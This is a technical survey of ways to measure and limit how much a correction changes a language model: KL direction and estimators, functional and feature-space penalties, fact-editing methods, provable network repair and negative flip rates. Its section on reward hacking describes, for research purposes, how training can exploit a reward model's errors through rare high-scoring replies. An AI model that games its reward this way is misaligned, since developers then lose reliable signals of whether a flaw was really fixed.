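Reverse KL mainly penalizes new behavior. That suits a correction, whose purpose is to remove something, but removing useful behavior adds just as little reverse KL as removing a flaw. If a model asks a clarifying question in 2% of its replies to some prompt, a correction that stops this adds only about 0.02 nats. Forward KL would penalize that loss heavily, but it would penalize removing the flaw just as heavily.

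For the flaw itself, the direction of the divergence affects the measured size of the change more than it affects which model is chosen. Suppose the developer fixes the corrected flaw rate at some level above zero. Both divergences then split into a part that depends only on the flaw rate and a part that measures changes within the clean and the flawed replies. The second part is zero when the correction leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, so the same model minimizes both divergences. The direction can affect which model is chosen when a network's shared weights prevent it from representing that model exactly.

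In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study how the direction of the KL divergence affects old behavior in a setting simple enough to solve. Old and new behavior are two bell curves, and the trained model is a mixture that gives weight w to the old curve and 1 − w to the new one. Their divergences compare the trained model with a training target, not with the original model. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, as supervised fine-tuning does, while reverse KL averages over the trained model's own outputs, as RL does.

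With forward KL and a target containing only new examples, the best value of w is zero, even if the model already represents the old behavior perfectly. When the two curves don't overlap, the loss contains the term log[1/(1 − w)], which is 0.69 when w is a half and 0.11 when w is a tenth. Training can keep reducing this term by lowering w, which removes more of the old behavior. With reverse KL and a target in which the old behavior has a share α, the best value of w is α. The training signal that could distort the old curve is also tiny if the curves are far apart, because it shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between them.

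Whether training uses reverse or forward KL, the old behavior is protected by being included in the target distribution. The two objectives compared here have different targets, so the comparison doesn't show that reverse KL prevents forgetting or that forward KL causes it. Reverse KL toward new examples alone would also be lowest at w = 0, because a divergence reaches zero only when the two distributions match. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a fraction λ of the supervised examples come from the old behavior, forward KL is lowest at w = λ. RL with a KL penalty has the advantage of including the old behavior automatically, since its target is the original model's own distribution, reweighted by the reward.

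Training that averages over the model's own outputs also can't protect behavior that never appears in a sample. If old behavior has fallen to 1% of outputs, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none of it, in which case that training step is based only on the new behavior. Drawing 5% of each batch from old examples lowers the chance to 2%. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient unchanged.

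These results suggest using the two directions for different inputs. On target inputs, forward KL would resist the correction, so reverse KL makes more sense. On off-target inputs there is no flaw to remove, and forward KL would do more to protect rare but useful replies. Forward KL is also convenient there because the developer can sample the original model's replies once and reuse them throughout training.

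### Estimating the penalty during training

So far we have treated a reply as a single choice, but a language model generates it token by token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of the token log probabilities. The reverse KL for whole replies is therefore the sum, over token positions, of the reverse KL between the two models' next-token distributions, averaged over replies that the new model generates.

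A limit on KL has to specify whether it applies per token or to the whole reply. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token looks small, but it adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token reply, where Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much the output probabilities can differ.

The whole-reply divergence is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it exactly (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). The simplest estimate, K1, is the difference already described, log new − log original for a sampled reply. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward usually arrives only at the end of a reply, whereas the KL penalty applies at every token.

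K1 is correct on average but noisy, and a single estimate can be negative even though the true divergence never is. For the 5% flaw, with each reply treated as a single choice, K1 is 0.05 for a clean reply and −3.95 for a flawed one. After the correction, about one in a thousand samples is flawed, so the average is the true value, 0.046.

K3, a popular alternative, takes the ratio original/new and computes ratio − 1 − log(ratio). It is also correct on average, and it can't be negative. It is usually less noisy than K1 when the two models are close, but Amini and colleagues show that this isn't guaranteed and that its variance can be unbounded. In the same example, K3 is about 0.001 on a clean reply and 47 on a flawed one, which makes it roughly twelve times as noisy as K1. As the correction works better, flawed replies become rarer and their K3 values become larger.

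Amini and colleagues' estimator uses the full next-token distributions at each step, which both models compute anyway, instead of only the probability of the token the model picked. It is never noisier than K1. They tested it by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews. Training was more stable than with the standard estimate, and the resulting models more often had the best available trade-off between reward and KL.

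An accurate estimate can still push the weights the wrong way. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that these do different things:

- K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for reverse KL.
- K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without holding the model back.
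- K3 in the reward gives a wrong gradient, and training partly or completely collapsed at every β they tried.
- K3 in the loss gives the gradient of *forward* KL at each token. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, works this way.

Developers who believe they are limiting reverse KL may therefore be limiting something else. The difference affected performance. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on math problems with β at 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on math tests and 19% on science tests outside the training domain. On a Llama model, the larger gain was on math, at 16%, compared with 4% on science. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact sizes, but K1 in the reward did better on both models.

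### When the reward is wrong

The argument so far assumes that the reward identifies the flaw correctly. Real reward models make mistakes, and training tends to produce replies that exploit them, which is known as *reward hacking*. Developers have long used the KL penalty to limit this, on the theory that a reward model is most accurate on replies like those it was trained on.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence does not always limit a model's average reward. If errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, then for any average reward and any KL limit, however strict, some model reaches that reward within that limit. Pinsker's inequality does not prevent this, because it limits changes in probabilities but cannot limit the average of a quantity that has no maximum.

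A model can raise its average score by making very rare, very high-scoring replies slightly less rare. Suppose the original model's replies score above t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1, which gives an average score of 2. A new model raises that probability to 10/t for one large t, which alone contributes at least 10 to its average score. Its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.01 nats when t is 10,000, and about 0.00015 nats when t is a million. The true quality of the replies hardly needs to change, since at least 99.9% of them come from the same distribution as before.

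In this example, KL does preserve the original behavior, but the correction fails because the reward goes up while the flaw remains. That preservation helps little if the rare high-scoring replies are dangerous.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then the best model's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The scores of two public reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for replies that one of these models would score too highly. Giving the best such reply they found 1% of the time would have required a change of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and they warn that future reward models could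 have heavier tails.

The −1 reward for flawed replies has a fixed range, which rules out their worst case. But a bounded reward can still be wrong. Suppose a detector misses one flawed reply in five and never flags a clean one. Conditioning on passing the detector reduces a 5% flaw rate to about 1%, which may be good enough. It reduces a 90% flaw rate only to 64%, because most of the replies that pass are flawed ones the detector missed. The result is still the smallest KL change that makes every reply pass the detector.

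Earlier experiments had also suggested that the KL penalty does less to prevent reward hacking than its popularity implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports Gao and colleagues' finding that explicit KL penalties increased the imperfect reward achieved at a given KL distance but not the true reward. Stopping training early, which also limits KL, did about as well.

Recent proposals mostly try to keep the model where the reward is reliable, without assuming that it must stay close to the original model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces KL with a penalty on replies whose internal features are far from those of the supervised model's replies, relative to how much each feature normally varies. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead changes the reward model so that it avoids overrating unfamiliar replies. Removing the KL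 penalty led to reward hacking and much worse results with an ordinary reward model, but the penalty was unnecessary with the pessimistic one.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalize the size of the gradient during training. They reason that a hacked reward is often a sharp peak, where a slightly different reply would score much lower, and that a large gradient is a warning sign of such a peak. In one run, a small model learned grade-school math with a somewhat larger model judging its answers, and the gradient grew just as the small model began to exploit the judge's mistakes. Penalizing the gradient prevented this, and the method outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments. However, their theory assumes continuous outputs, and they don't show that the method avoids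 broad regions where the reward is wrong everywhere.

All three proposals are meant to make the reward work better, not to keep unrelated behavior the same, so a developer making a correction might want to use one of them as well as a KL penalty.

### Why some recipes drop the penalty

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes a KL penalty as typical of RLHF. In RL for reasoning, where a program can often check the final answer, several developers have stopped using one. Ackermann and colleagues give GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, as examples. The penalty slows training and may not improve the result, and a rule that checks answers is harder to hack than a learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or another language model acting as a judge.

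Some developers also want training to change the model a lot. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a team that removed the KL penalty when training on long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that a large divergence is fine if it improves reasoning. The same paper calls KL regularization a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad reward without fixing it, and recommends improving the reward itself. Shah and colleagues' results partly fit this view. Stronger penalties lowered math performance, but a KL penalty stabilized training when the samples came from an outdated copy of the model.

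RL can favor small KL changes even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for a pass-or-fail reward, RL without the penalty converges to the fully successful model closest to the original in reverse KL, because it starts from the original model and only reweights replies that the current model already gives. The proof requires conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result of a particular run.

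These recipes are weak evidence against using KL for corrections. Their developers accept large changes to gain new abilities, while someone removing a flaw wants most behavior to stay the same. Flaws such as sycophancy are also hard to check with a simple rule, so the reward will often come from a learned judge, and Ackermann and colleagues think dropping the penalty is risky in that case.

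## The case for measuring change in the function the model computes

A trained model computes a function from inputs to outputs, and a flaw is a region of inputs where that function gives the wrong outputs. On this view, a correction is small if it changes the outputs in that region and nowhere else, no matter how far the weights move.

The KL penalty in RLHF also compares outputs, but only on the training prompts. If a correction for sycophancy trains only on conversations in which the user pushes back, the penalty never compares the original and corrected models on a request for a recipe. A functional penalty can compare them on any inputs the developer chooses, and KL is one way to measure the difference.

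Functional distance can also compare numbers that sampled text does not reveal. Suppose a model's raw score for the right answer is 7 higher than for the only alternative, and a correction widens the gap to 10. The probability of the right answer rises from 99.91% to 99.995%, a forward KL of only 0.002 nats, which no reader would notice. But if a user later offers evidence that reduces the gap by 8, the original model changes its answer and the corrected one doesn't. Ma and colleagues found this kind of stubbornness after training against sycophancy. A penalty on squared differences in raw scores would have been large for the change from 7 to 10. Internal features can also change with little visible effect on the output, and later layers may rely on them for other inputs.

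### Distance between two functions

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, gave an early and simple version of the measure. The squared L2 distance between two networks f and g is

**‖f − g‖² = average over inputs x of |f(x) − g(x)|²,**

where the inputs come from the data distribution. A few hundred examples were generally enough to estimate the distance to within a few percent. Their networks classified images, and they compared probabilities, so their version would have missed the change in raw scores above.

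They used it to test whether weight distance can stand in for change in the function. Three copies of a small network, trained from different random weights, started far apart in weight space and moved further apart, although their functions started out almost the same and at first changed in almost the same way. A given movement of the weights also changed the function more early in training than later, and the ratio between the two distances settled only when test error stopped improving. For most of training, the two distances measured from one pass through the data to the next were negatively correlated.

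A limit on weight distance that is safe for one model may therefore be too loose for another. The steady ratio late in training gives some support to using weight distance, since developers usually correct models that have finished training. But correcting a model means training it on new data with a new objective, and this experiment doesn't show that the ratio stays steady then.

Benjamin and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty in training. They trained a network on eight of the shuffled-digit tasks in a row and stored 1,024 earlier examples along with the network's old outputs on them. Penalizing departures from those outputs preserved performance on the first task better than EWC or retraining on the same examples with their true labels. It did not beat synaptic intelligence, another penalty that weights each parameter by its importance. Storing the examples takes less memory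 than EWC, whose extra numbers for this network take up as much room as 1,465 digit images.

### Preserving internal features

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, apply the same idea inside the network. Their method, LDIFS, trains on

**new-task loss + λ · average of ‖Φ_new(x) − Φ_original(x)‖²,**

where Φ(x) joins the activations from several layers into one long vector. Preserving only the last layer's features did little to reduce forgetting.

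They tested it mainly on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. After fine-tuning CLIP on one dataset, they trained a new linear classifier on its features for each of several other datasets, and compared each classifier's accuracy with that of one trained on the original features. The table shows three of the ten cases, with accuracy on the new task in brackets.

| Fine-tuned on | No penalty | Weight penalty (L2-SP) | Feature penalty (LDIFS) |
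|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | −8.7 (97.5%) | −2.1 (96.5%) | −0.3 (97.0%) |
| Satellite images | −3.8 (98.9%) | −0.9 (98.2%) | +1.3 (98.2%) |
| Traffic signs | −0.9 (98.5%) | +1.2 (95.0%) | +1.3 (97.8%) |

LDIFS let the weights move further than L2-SP did but kept the features closer to the originals. When the new task was recognizing traffic signs, the two penalties protected other abilities about equally, but L2-SP reduced accuracy on that task more. The functional view predicts this result, because a weight penalty also restricts harmless weight changes.

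More surprisingly, the penalty also worked on inputs it didn't cover. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied it only to satellite images, the features also stayed close to the originals on traffic signs and on photographs of animals and vehicles. This is plausibly because the same layers process every image, so holding their activations steady on thousands of varied images leaves little freedom to change them on others. Researchers have since tried LDIFS on language models, to stop narrow fine-tuning from causing general misbehavior.

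The linear-classifier test is lenient, though, because it checks only whether the features still contain the information needed to recognize something. A model can pass it even if its answers have changed. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that after fine-tuning, the image features may no longer line up with CLIP's text features, which the unmodified model uses to classify images.

Comparing features also brings back the problem of arbitrary units. In the network b · ReLU(a·x), the hundredfold rescaling that left every output unchanged also makes the hidden activation 100 times larger, so a feature penalty would measure an enormous change. Only comparing the final outputs avoids this problem entirely.

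### Combining function and weight terms

Khan and Swaroop (2021) show in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors* that combining a functional penalty with a weight penalty can sometimes reproduce the model that retraining from scratch would have produced. Their combined penalty, the K-prior, adds a measure of how much predictions changed on stored inputs to a measure of how far the weights moved.

The clearest case is logistic regression. Let φᵢ be the features of training example i, yᵢ its label (0 or 1), and pᵢ(w) the predicted probability under weights w. If the original training added (δ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, the gradient of its objective was

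**Σ φᵢ · (pᵢ(w) − yᵢ) + δw.**

The K-prior replaces each label with the original model's prediction, and pulls the weights toward the original weights w₀ instead of toward zero. If the developer has stored every training input, its gradient is

**Σ φᵢ · (pᵢ(w) − pᵢ(w₀)) + δ(w − w₀).**

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves Σ φᵢ · (pᵢ(w₀) − yᵢ) + δw₀, the gradient of the original objective at w₀. This is zero because training ended at the minimum, so the two gradients are identical for every w. A developer who adds the loss on some new examples to the K-prior and minimizes the sum gets exactly the model that retraining on all the data would give, without needing the old labels. To remove an example's influence, the developer subtracts its loss instead. The weight term is essential because it replaces the regularizer used in the original training.

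Storing every input would save little over retraining. If the developer leaves some out, the gradient is wrong by the sum of φᵢ · (pᵢ(w) − pᵢ(w₀)) over the missing inputs. The most valuable inputs to store are therefore those where the old and new models' predictions will differ, but nobody knows these in advance. Khan and Swaroop store the inputs whose original predictions were closest to 0.5, since these predictions respond most to a change in the weights. Choosing inputs at random often gave much worse results.

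In a deep network, the recovery is not exact because the features depend on the weights. This leaves an extra term that depends partly on the original model's errors on its training data. The K-prior still often matched full retraining with 2 to 10% of the old data on small problems, including a network with one hidden layer that separated odd digits from even ones. When Khan and Swaroop trained a network on nine tenths of a photograph dataset and then added the rest, the K-prior fell short of full retraining even with half of the old data stored, although softening the stored predictions narrowed the gap.

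Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, explains why the two kinds of penalty fit together. He starts from a probability distribution over weights, q₀, which summarizes what the old data taught the model. To add a new example, the developer looks for the distribution q that minimizes

**new loss + KL(q || q₀) + Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ̂ᵢ),**

with the losses averaged over q. The KL divergence here compares distributions over weights, not over replies. For each old example, ℓᵢ is its true loss and ℓ̂ᵢ is the approximation to that loss that q₀ retains. If q₀ is a bell curve and the developer drops the last term, the result is a quadratic weight penalty like EWC. In a linear model with squared loss and the simplest bell curve, the last term is half the squared difference between the old and new predictions, which is the penalty Benjamin and colleagues used.

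On this account, the function term corrects errors in how the weight penalty represents the old data. In the same linear model, a bell curve that includes how the weights interact leaves nothing to correct, so the weight penalty alone is enough. In a neural network, even matching the original model's predictions leaves an error, which grows as the network departs from its linear approximation and is larger where the original model fitted the data badly. Only crude weight penalties are practical for large models, so developers using them should expect to gain more from storing examples.

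### Editing a fact through one layer

ROME, which treats a layer as a store of keys and values, belongs to a family called locate-then-edit methods. As Liu and colleagues show, many of them choose the weight change Δ that minimizes

**Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ · Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖².**

W is the layer's weight matrix. The first sum runs over the edits. Each key kᵢ is the activation entering the layer at a decisive token, usually the last token of the subject's name, and mᵢ is the value that would make the model give the new answer. Editors typically find mᵢ by gradient descent. The second sum runs over keys to preserve, usually from Wikipedia text, and Δkⱼ is the change in the layer's output on key j. The penalty is therefore a squared functional distance measured at one layer.

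Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives a closed-form solution. Put the edited keys side by side in a matrix K_E, the preserved keys in K_P and the new values in M. Then

**Δ = (M − WK_E) · K_Eᵀ · (K_E K_Eᵀ + λ K_P K_Pᵀ)⁻¹.**

The first factor is the difference between the values the edits require and the values the layer now returns. The second directs the change toward inputs whose keys resemble the edited ones. The inverse shrinks the change along directions where the preserved keys have large components, and λ sets how strongly. An editor can compute K_P K_Pᵀ once and reuse it, so preserving many keys adds almost no computation per edit.

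For a single edit with key k, the solution closes a fraction s/(λ + s) of the gap, where s = kᵀ(K_P K_Pᵀ)⁻¹k. The value of s is large when few preserved keys point in the same direction as k. In the two-weight example, s is 101, which accounts for the 99% correction. As λ approaches zero, the edit becomes exact, as in ROME. At the other extreme, AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave the layer's output on the preserved keys unchanged.

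The penalty is convenient, but it compares only one layer's output, and later layers can amplify a small difference there or cancel a large one.

### Many edits in sequence

Facts change, so a developer may need to edit the same model thousands of times. If each edit penalizes only its own change from the latest model, thousands of small changes can add up to a large one. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that methods of this kind typically degrade after a few hundred edits. Adding the keys of earlier edits to the preserved set lets them work for thousands of edits. Solving for all the edits in one batch still works at 10,000.

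They show that a sequential method can match the batch result exactly. For each new edit, with key k and value m, the update to the current weights W simplifies to

**W + (m − Wk) · kᵀA⁻¹,**

where A is λ K_P K_Pᵀ plus the sum of kkᵀ over every edit so far, including the new one. The editor computes each key and value with the original model, so the objective stays fixed as the edits accumulate. The worst-case size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, and logarithmically for those that protect them, but has a fixed limit for this update. The exact match holds when the edits change one layer, or several layers with independent objectives.

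After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, an open model, 91.3% of the edits still worked. Accuracy on a general knowledge test was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after 1,000 edits. But the model kept its original answer on only 8.8% of the unrelated questions in one standard dataset, and the figure was already as low as 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits. Part of this may come from how editing researchers score locality, but a small average change on Wikipedia keys can also occur alongside large changes on the kinds of questions in that dataset.

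A KL penalty does surprisingly well on the same problem. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) fine-tunes one weight matrix on all the edits together. It raises the probability of each new answer only until it reaches 85%, and uses forward KL to keep the remaining probabilities at that position in their original proportions. It also penalizes any change in the next-token probabilities earlier in the prompt. The penalty covers only the prompts being edited and uses no preserved inputs. The table compares methods after 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct.

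| Method | Edit success | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| Joint fine-tuning without the KL terms (LocFT-BF) | 99.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

This result counts against the claim that a developer must compare the models on preserved inputs, because a penalty on the training inputs alone also protected behavior elsewhere, as it did with LDIFS. The comparison with joint fine-tuning is the most informative, because that method also trains on the whole set of edits at once. ROME and AlphaEdit were handicapped by making their edits in sequence, and the test did not include the update that matches batch editing. KLOD's edits carried over to rephrased questions less often than those of joint fine-tuning (47% against 56%), so some of its locality may come from narrower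 edits.

### Patching a linear region

Editing methods keep the average change small. For some networks, a developer can guarantee that a repair changes nothing at all outside a chosen neighborhood. A ReLU network computes a single linear function on all the inputs that switch the same units on and off. Each such set of inputs is a *linear region* with flat boundaries. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, repair a faulty input by patching its region in four steps:

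1. Read off the linear inequalities that define the region from the units that are on at the faulty input.
2. Solve a linear program for a patch p(x) = c·x + d that makes the output acceptable throughout the region and has the smallest possible maximum size there.
3. Build a small ReLU network g(x) that equals 1 in the region and falls to 0 a short distance outside it.
4. Add ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K) to the original output, where K is at least as large as p ever gets.

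Inside the region, g is 1 and the added expression reduces to p. Where g is 0, both terms of the expression are zero, so the output doesn't change.

In their example, the network computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1, and its output should never exceed 2 or fall below 0. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. In that region both units are on, and the output peaks at 3 when both inputs are 1. Subtracting a third of the output brings the whole region within limits. The largest change is 1, and no valid patch can do better, since the peak has to come down by 1. (The patch they print, −½x₁ − ½x₂, has the same maximum but takes the output at (0.2, 0.4) down to −0.3.)

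If g falls steeply enough, regions that don't touch the patched one keep exactly their old outputs. Neighboring regions can change near the border, but any that met the specification before still do. The largest change on any input is also as small as it can be for a repair that is linear on the region.

Minimizing change in the function can give very different results from minimizing change in the weights. One test used a digit classifier that its owner had watermarked by training it to give preset labels to certain images. An earlier method removed 100 of these labels by looking for the smallest change to the last layer's weights, and accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 96.8% to 5.1%. Removing the labels with patches left accuracy at 96.8%.

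The same precision limits what a patch can fix. Fu and Li patched another digit classifier to correct 100 of the images it had misclassified in a 10,000-image test set, and its accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. Those 100 images would account for that increase by themselves, so the patches seem to have corrected almost nothing else. Someone who wants to remove sycophancy can't patch every conversation separately.

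### Why language models are harder to patch

Large language models don't have linear regions, because attention multiplies activations by one another and many models use smooth curves in place of ReLUs. The method also requires the desired behavior to be specified as linear conditions on the output, such as "this class gets the highest score." Nobody has such conditions for flattery in a 500-word reply.

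The size of the patch is another obstacle. Fu and Li tested a version of AlexNet, an image classifier, with about 60 million parameters, and built the patch on features near the end of the network. The patch still added 500,000 parameters on average, and one built on the raw image would have needed about a thousand times as many. Patching features also loses the guarantee about inputs, because two quite different images can have similar features. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports successful repairs on two deeper image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet18, using patches that take their input from the second-to-last layer, with several patches working much better than one.

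The closest equivalent for Transformers, the architecture behind language models, is *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which offers a weaker guarantee. According to the paper, earlier provable repairs of Transformers changed only the final layer. In a text classifier, that layer may have only two to five rows of weights, which leaves too little freedom to fix many inputs without breaking others. WARP changes the layer before it, looking for a small weight change that gives the right label on every input in a repair list and keeps the existing label on every input in a second list. It computes this change with a linear approximation, repeats the calculation until the constraints hold, and then checks them on the real network.

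In Hsu and colleagues' tests, every input on both lists ended up with the intended label. But the guarantee covers only those inputs and a small neighborhood around each repaired one, and it covers their labels, not their scores. They tested it on classifiers, not on models that write text. They also sometimes fine-tune two layers before the repair starts, and they define "existing label" as the label after that step, so their preservation figures leave out any changes the fine-tuning caused.

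### Which inputs count, and how much

The main objection to functional distance is that "all inputs" has no natural weighting. As *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* (2017) makes clear, the size of a function is undefined until someone chooses a measure over its inputs. Counting every input equally would be useless for language, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. But if a developer evaluates the change on a sample instead, they can only promise to preserve the model's behavior on that sample, not on all inputs.

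Benjamin and colleagues accept this and weight inputs by how often they occur in the data. That is sensible for typical behavior, but a few hundred examples can give a good estimate of the average and still provide little information about rare cases. If the correction has ruined the model's responses to one request in a thousand, a sample of 300 requests has a 74% chance of containing none of them.

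Fu and Li avoid having to weight inputs by minimizing the largest change on any input. For a language model, nobody can compute that maximum, and the input that attains it might be gibberish. Mukhoti and colleagues' practical answer is that the exact choice of inputs matters less if preserving features on the training data also preserves them elsewhere. Their evidence comes from image models, and a training set containing only arguments with users is much narrower than thousands of varied photographs.

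K-priors suggest a less arbitrary weighting. In logistic regression, counting each original training example once reproduces the old objective, and therefore the model that retraining would produce. A company that fine-tunes someone else's open model rarely has the original training data, but the stored inputs don't have to be real examples as long as they represent that data well. Like an importance-weighted penalty, a K-prior can also preserve the flaw, unless the developer subtracts the losses of the examples that caused it.

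## The case for measuring change in observed behavior

A model can help or harm people only through the answers it gives and the actions it takes. If a correction changes none of these on any input users send, nobody has much reason to care that the weights or an internal feature changed. A behavioral measure therefore counts changed answers and actions directly, and changes that make no practical difference count for little or nothing.

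KL divergence can rank a harmless rewording as a larger change than a new error. Suppose the original model answers "Canberra is the capital" 90% of the time and "The capital is Canberra" 10% of the time, and a correction swaps the two proportions. The KL divergence is 1.76 nats. If the correction instead raised the probability of a wrong answer from one in a million to 5%, the KL divergence would be at most 0.49 nats, whichever direction it is computed in. A developer with a fixed KL limit could therefore use up most of it on word order.

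### Counting changed answers

The *flip rate* is the share of inputs on which the corrected model's answer differs from the original model's. The correction is meant to cause flips on target inputs, while flips on off-target inputs are spillover.

A *negative flip* is an answer that was right before the change and wrong after it. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which introduced the idea for image classifiers, defines

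**negative flip rate = (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all inputs).**

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of inputs that the old model got right, rather than by all inputs. Suppose the original model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a correction loses 40 of those answers and gains 60 others. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, while the negative flip rate is 4% of all questions, or 5% of those the original model got right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, counts changes between right and wrong in both directions, which gives 10% here, but leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

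Which count to use depends on what the developer means by "as it was". If the developer means "no worse", only negative flips matter. A company whose software relies on the model's exact answers may need to count every flip, including improvements.

Negative flips are common when developers replace a whole model. Sheng and Lu compared successive releases of open models from four families. Qwen3 was about 4 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5 on average, but when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older model chose the blue whale (the benchmark's answer) and the newer one chose the howler monkey. In five pairs of models tested on a small set of programming tasks, the older model solved 43 to 125 tasks, and the newer one failed 10 to 17 of those. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in some updates, with more flips where the new model was only slightly better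 overall. Flips were especially common in summarization, where scores are continuous and even a slight drop can count as a flip.

Although a correction usually changes much less than a new release does, *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that negative flips were prevalent in language classifiers even after the slightest changes to training. It treats an update as a constrained problem, in which the new model should improve without getting wrong what the old model got right. To make the problem practical to solve, it relaxes the constraint and uses distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. So even a developer who defines change by behavior may have to train on one of the other measures.

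### Where flips and KL disagree

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and we could change their probabilities in two ways. The *total variation* of each change is half the sum of the absolute changes in the two probabilities.

| Before | After | Forward KL | Total variation | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.0008 | 0.02 | changes |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 | stays the same |

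The second change is more than 200 times larger than the first as measured by KL, but only the first changes the model's most likely answer. Users would therefore see only the first change under *greedy decoding*, where the model always gives its most likely answer.

However, chatbots usually sample their answers, and when they do, the flip rate is the misleading measure. The first change alters what users see only 2% of the time, while the second makes the less likely answer 20 times as common, which could be serious if that answer is wrong. A behavioral test therefore has to generate answers the same way the deployed model will.

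The same applies to checking that a flaw is gone. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edited an open model, OLMo-7B, to stop it from reproducing 634 short passages, one at a time. Under greedy decoding, it still reproduced 14.5% of them. When they generated 21 outputs per passage, also using sampling and other methods, at least one output reproduced the passage for 24.5% of the passages.

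*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured how closely flips follow KL in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The study compared each copy's most likely next token with the original's at the same positions in the same text. Flips grow roughly with the square root of KL, because KL grows with the square of a small disturbance.

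The problem comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose two copies each have an average KL of 0.01 nats over 100 tokens. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01 nats, while in the second, one token has a KL of 1 nat and the rest have zero. The average of the square roots is 0.1 in the first copy and 0.01 in the second, so the first should have roughly ten times as many flips. Total variation avoids this problem because it is proportional to the disturbance at each token. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation.

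Felicio then looked at pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both copies came from the same model and the same text, KL was lower for the copy with more flips in only 0.2% of pairs. When models and texts differed, this happened in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. A developer choosing between corrections to one model usually tests them all on the same prompts, so KL might be a good substitute for the flip rate there, if corrections disturb the outputs much as compression does. But Felicio didn't test fine-tuning, and the explanation for the 1.05 ratio assumes that the disturbance resembles random noise, which may not be true of a correction aimed at one behavior.

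A flip rate also doesn't measure how much the flips matter. Felicio removed weights from Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model, by two methods that gave the same KL and nearly the same flip rate on grade-school math. One copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Sheng and Lu found that no single signal, KL included, reliably predicts which answers will become wrong. The new model's confidence best predicted these errors on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often with code and harder math.

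### Success, generality and locality

Researchers who edit facts usually report efficacy, locality and a third score, *generality*, which is how often the model also gives the new answer when the question is reworded. They measure locality on questions unrelated to the edit. Deciding which questions are unrelated takes care, because some related answers should change along with the fact. After making 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once, Liu and colleagues measured 97.4% efficacy and 80.3% generality on a standard dataset.

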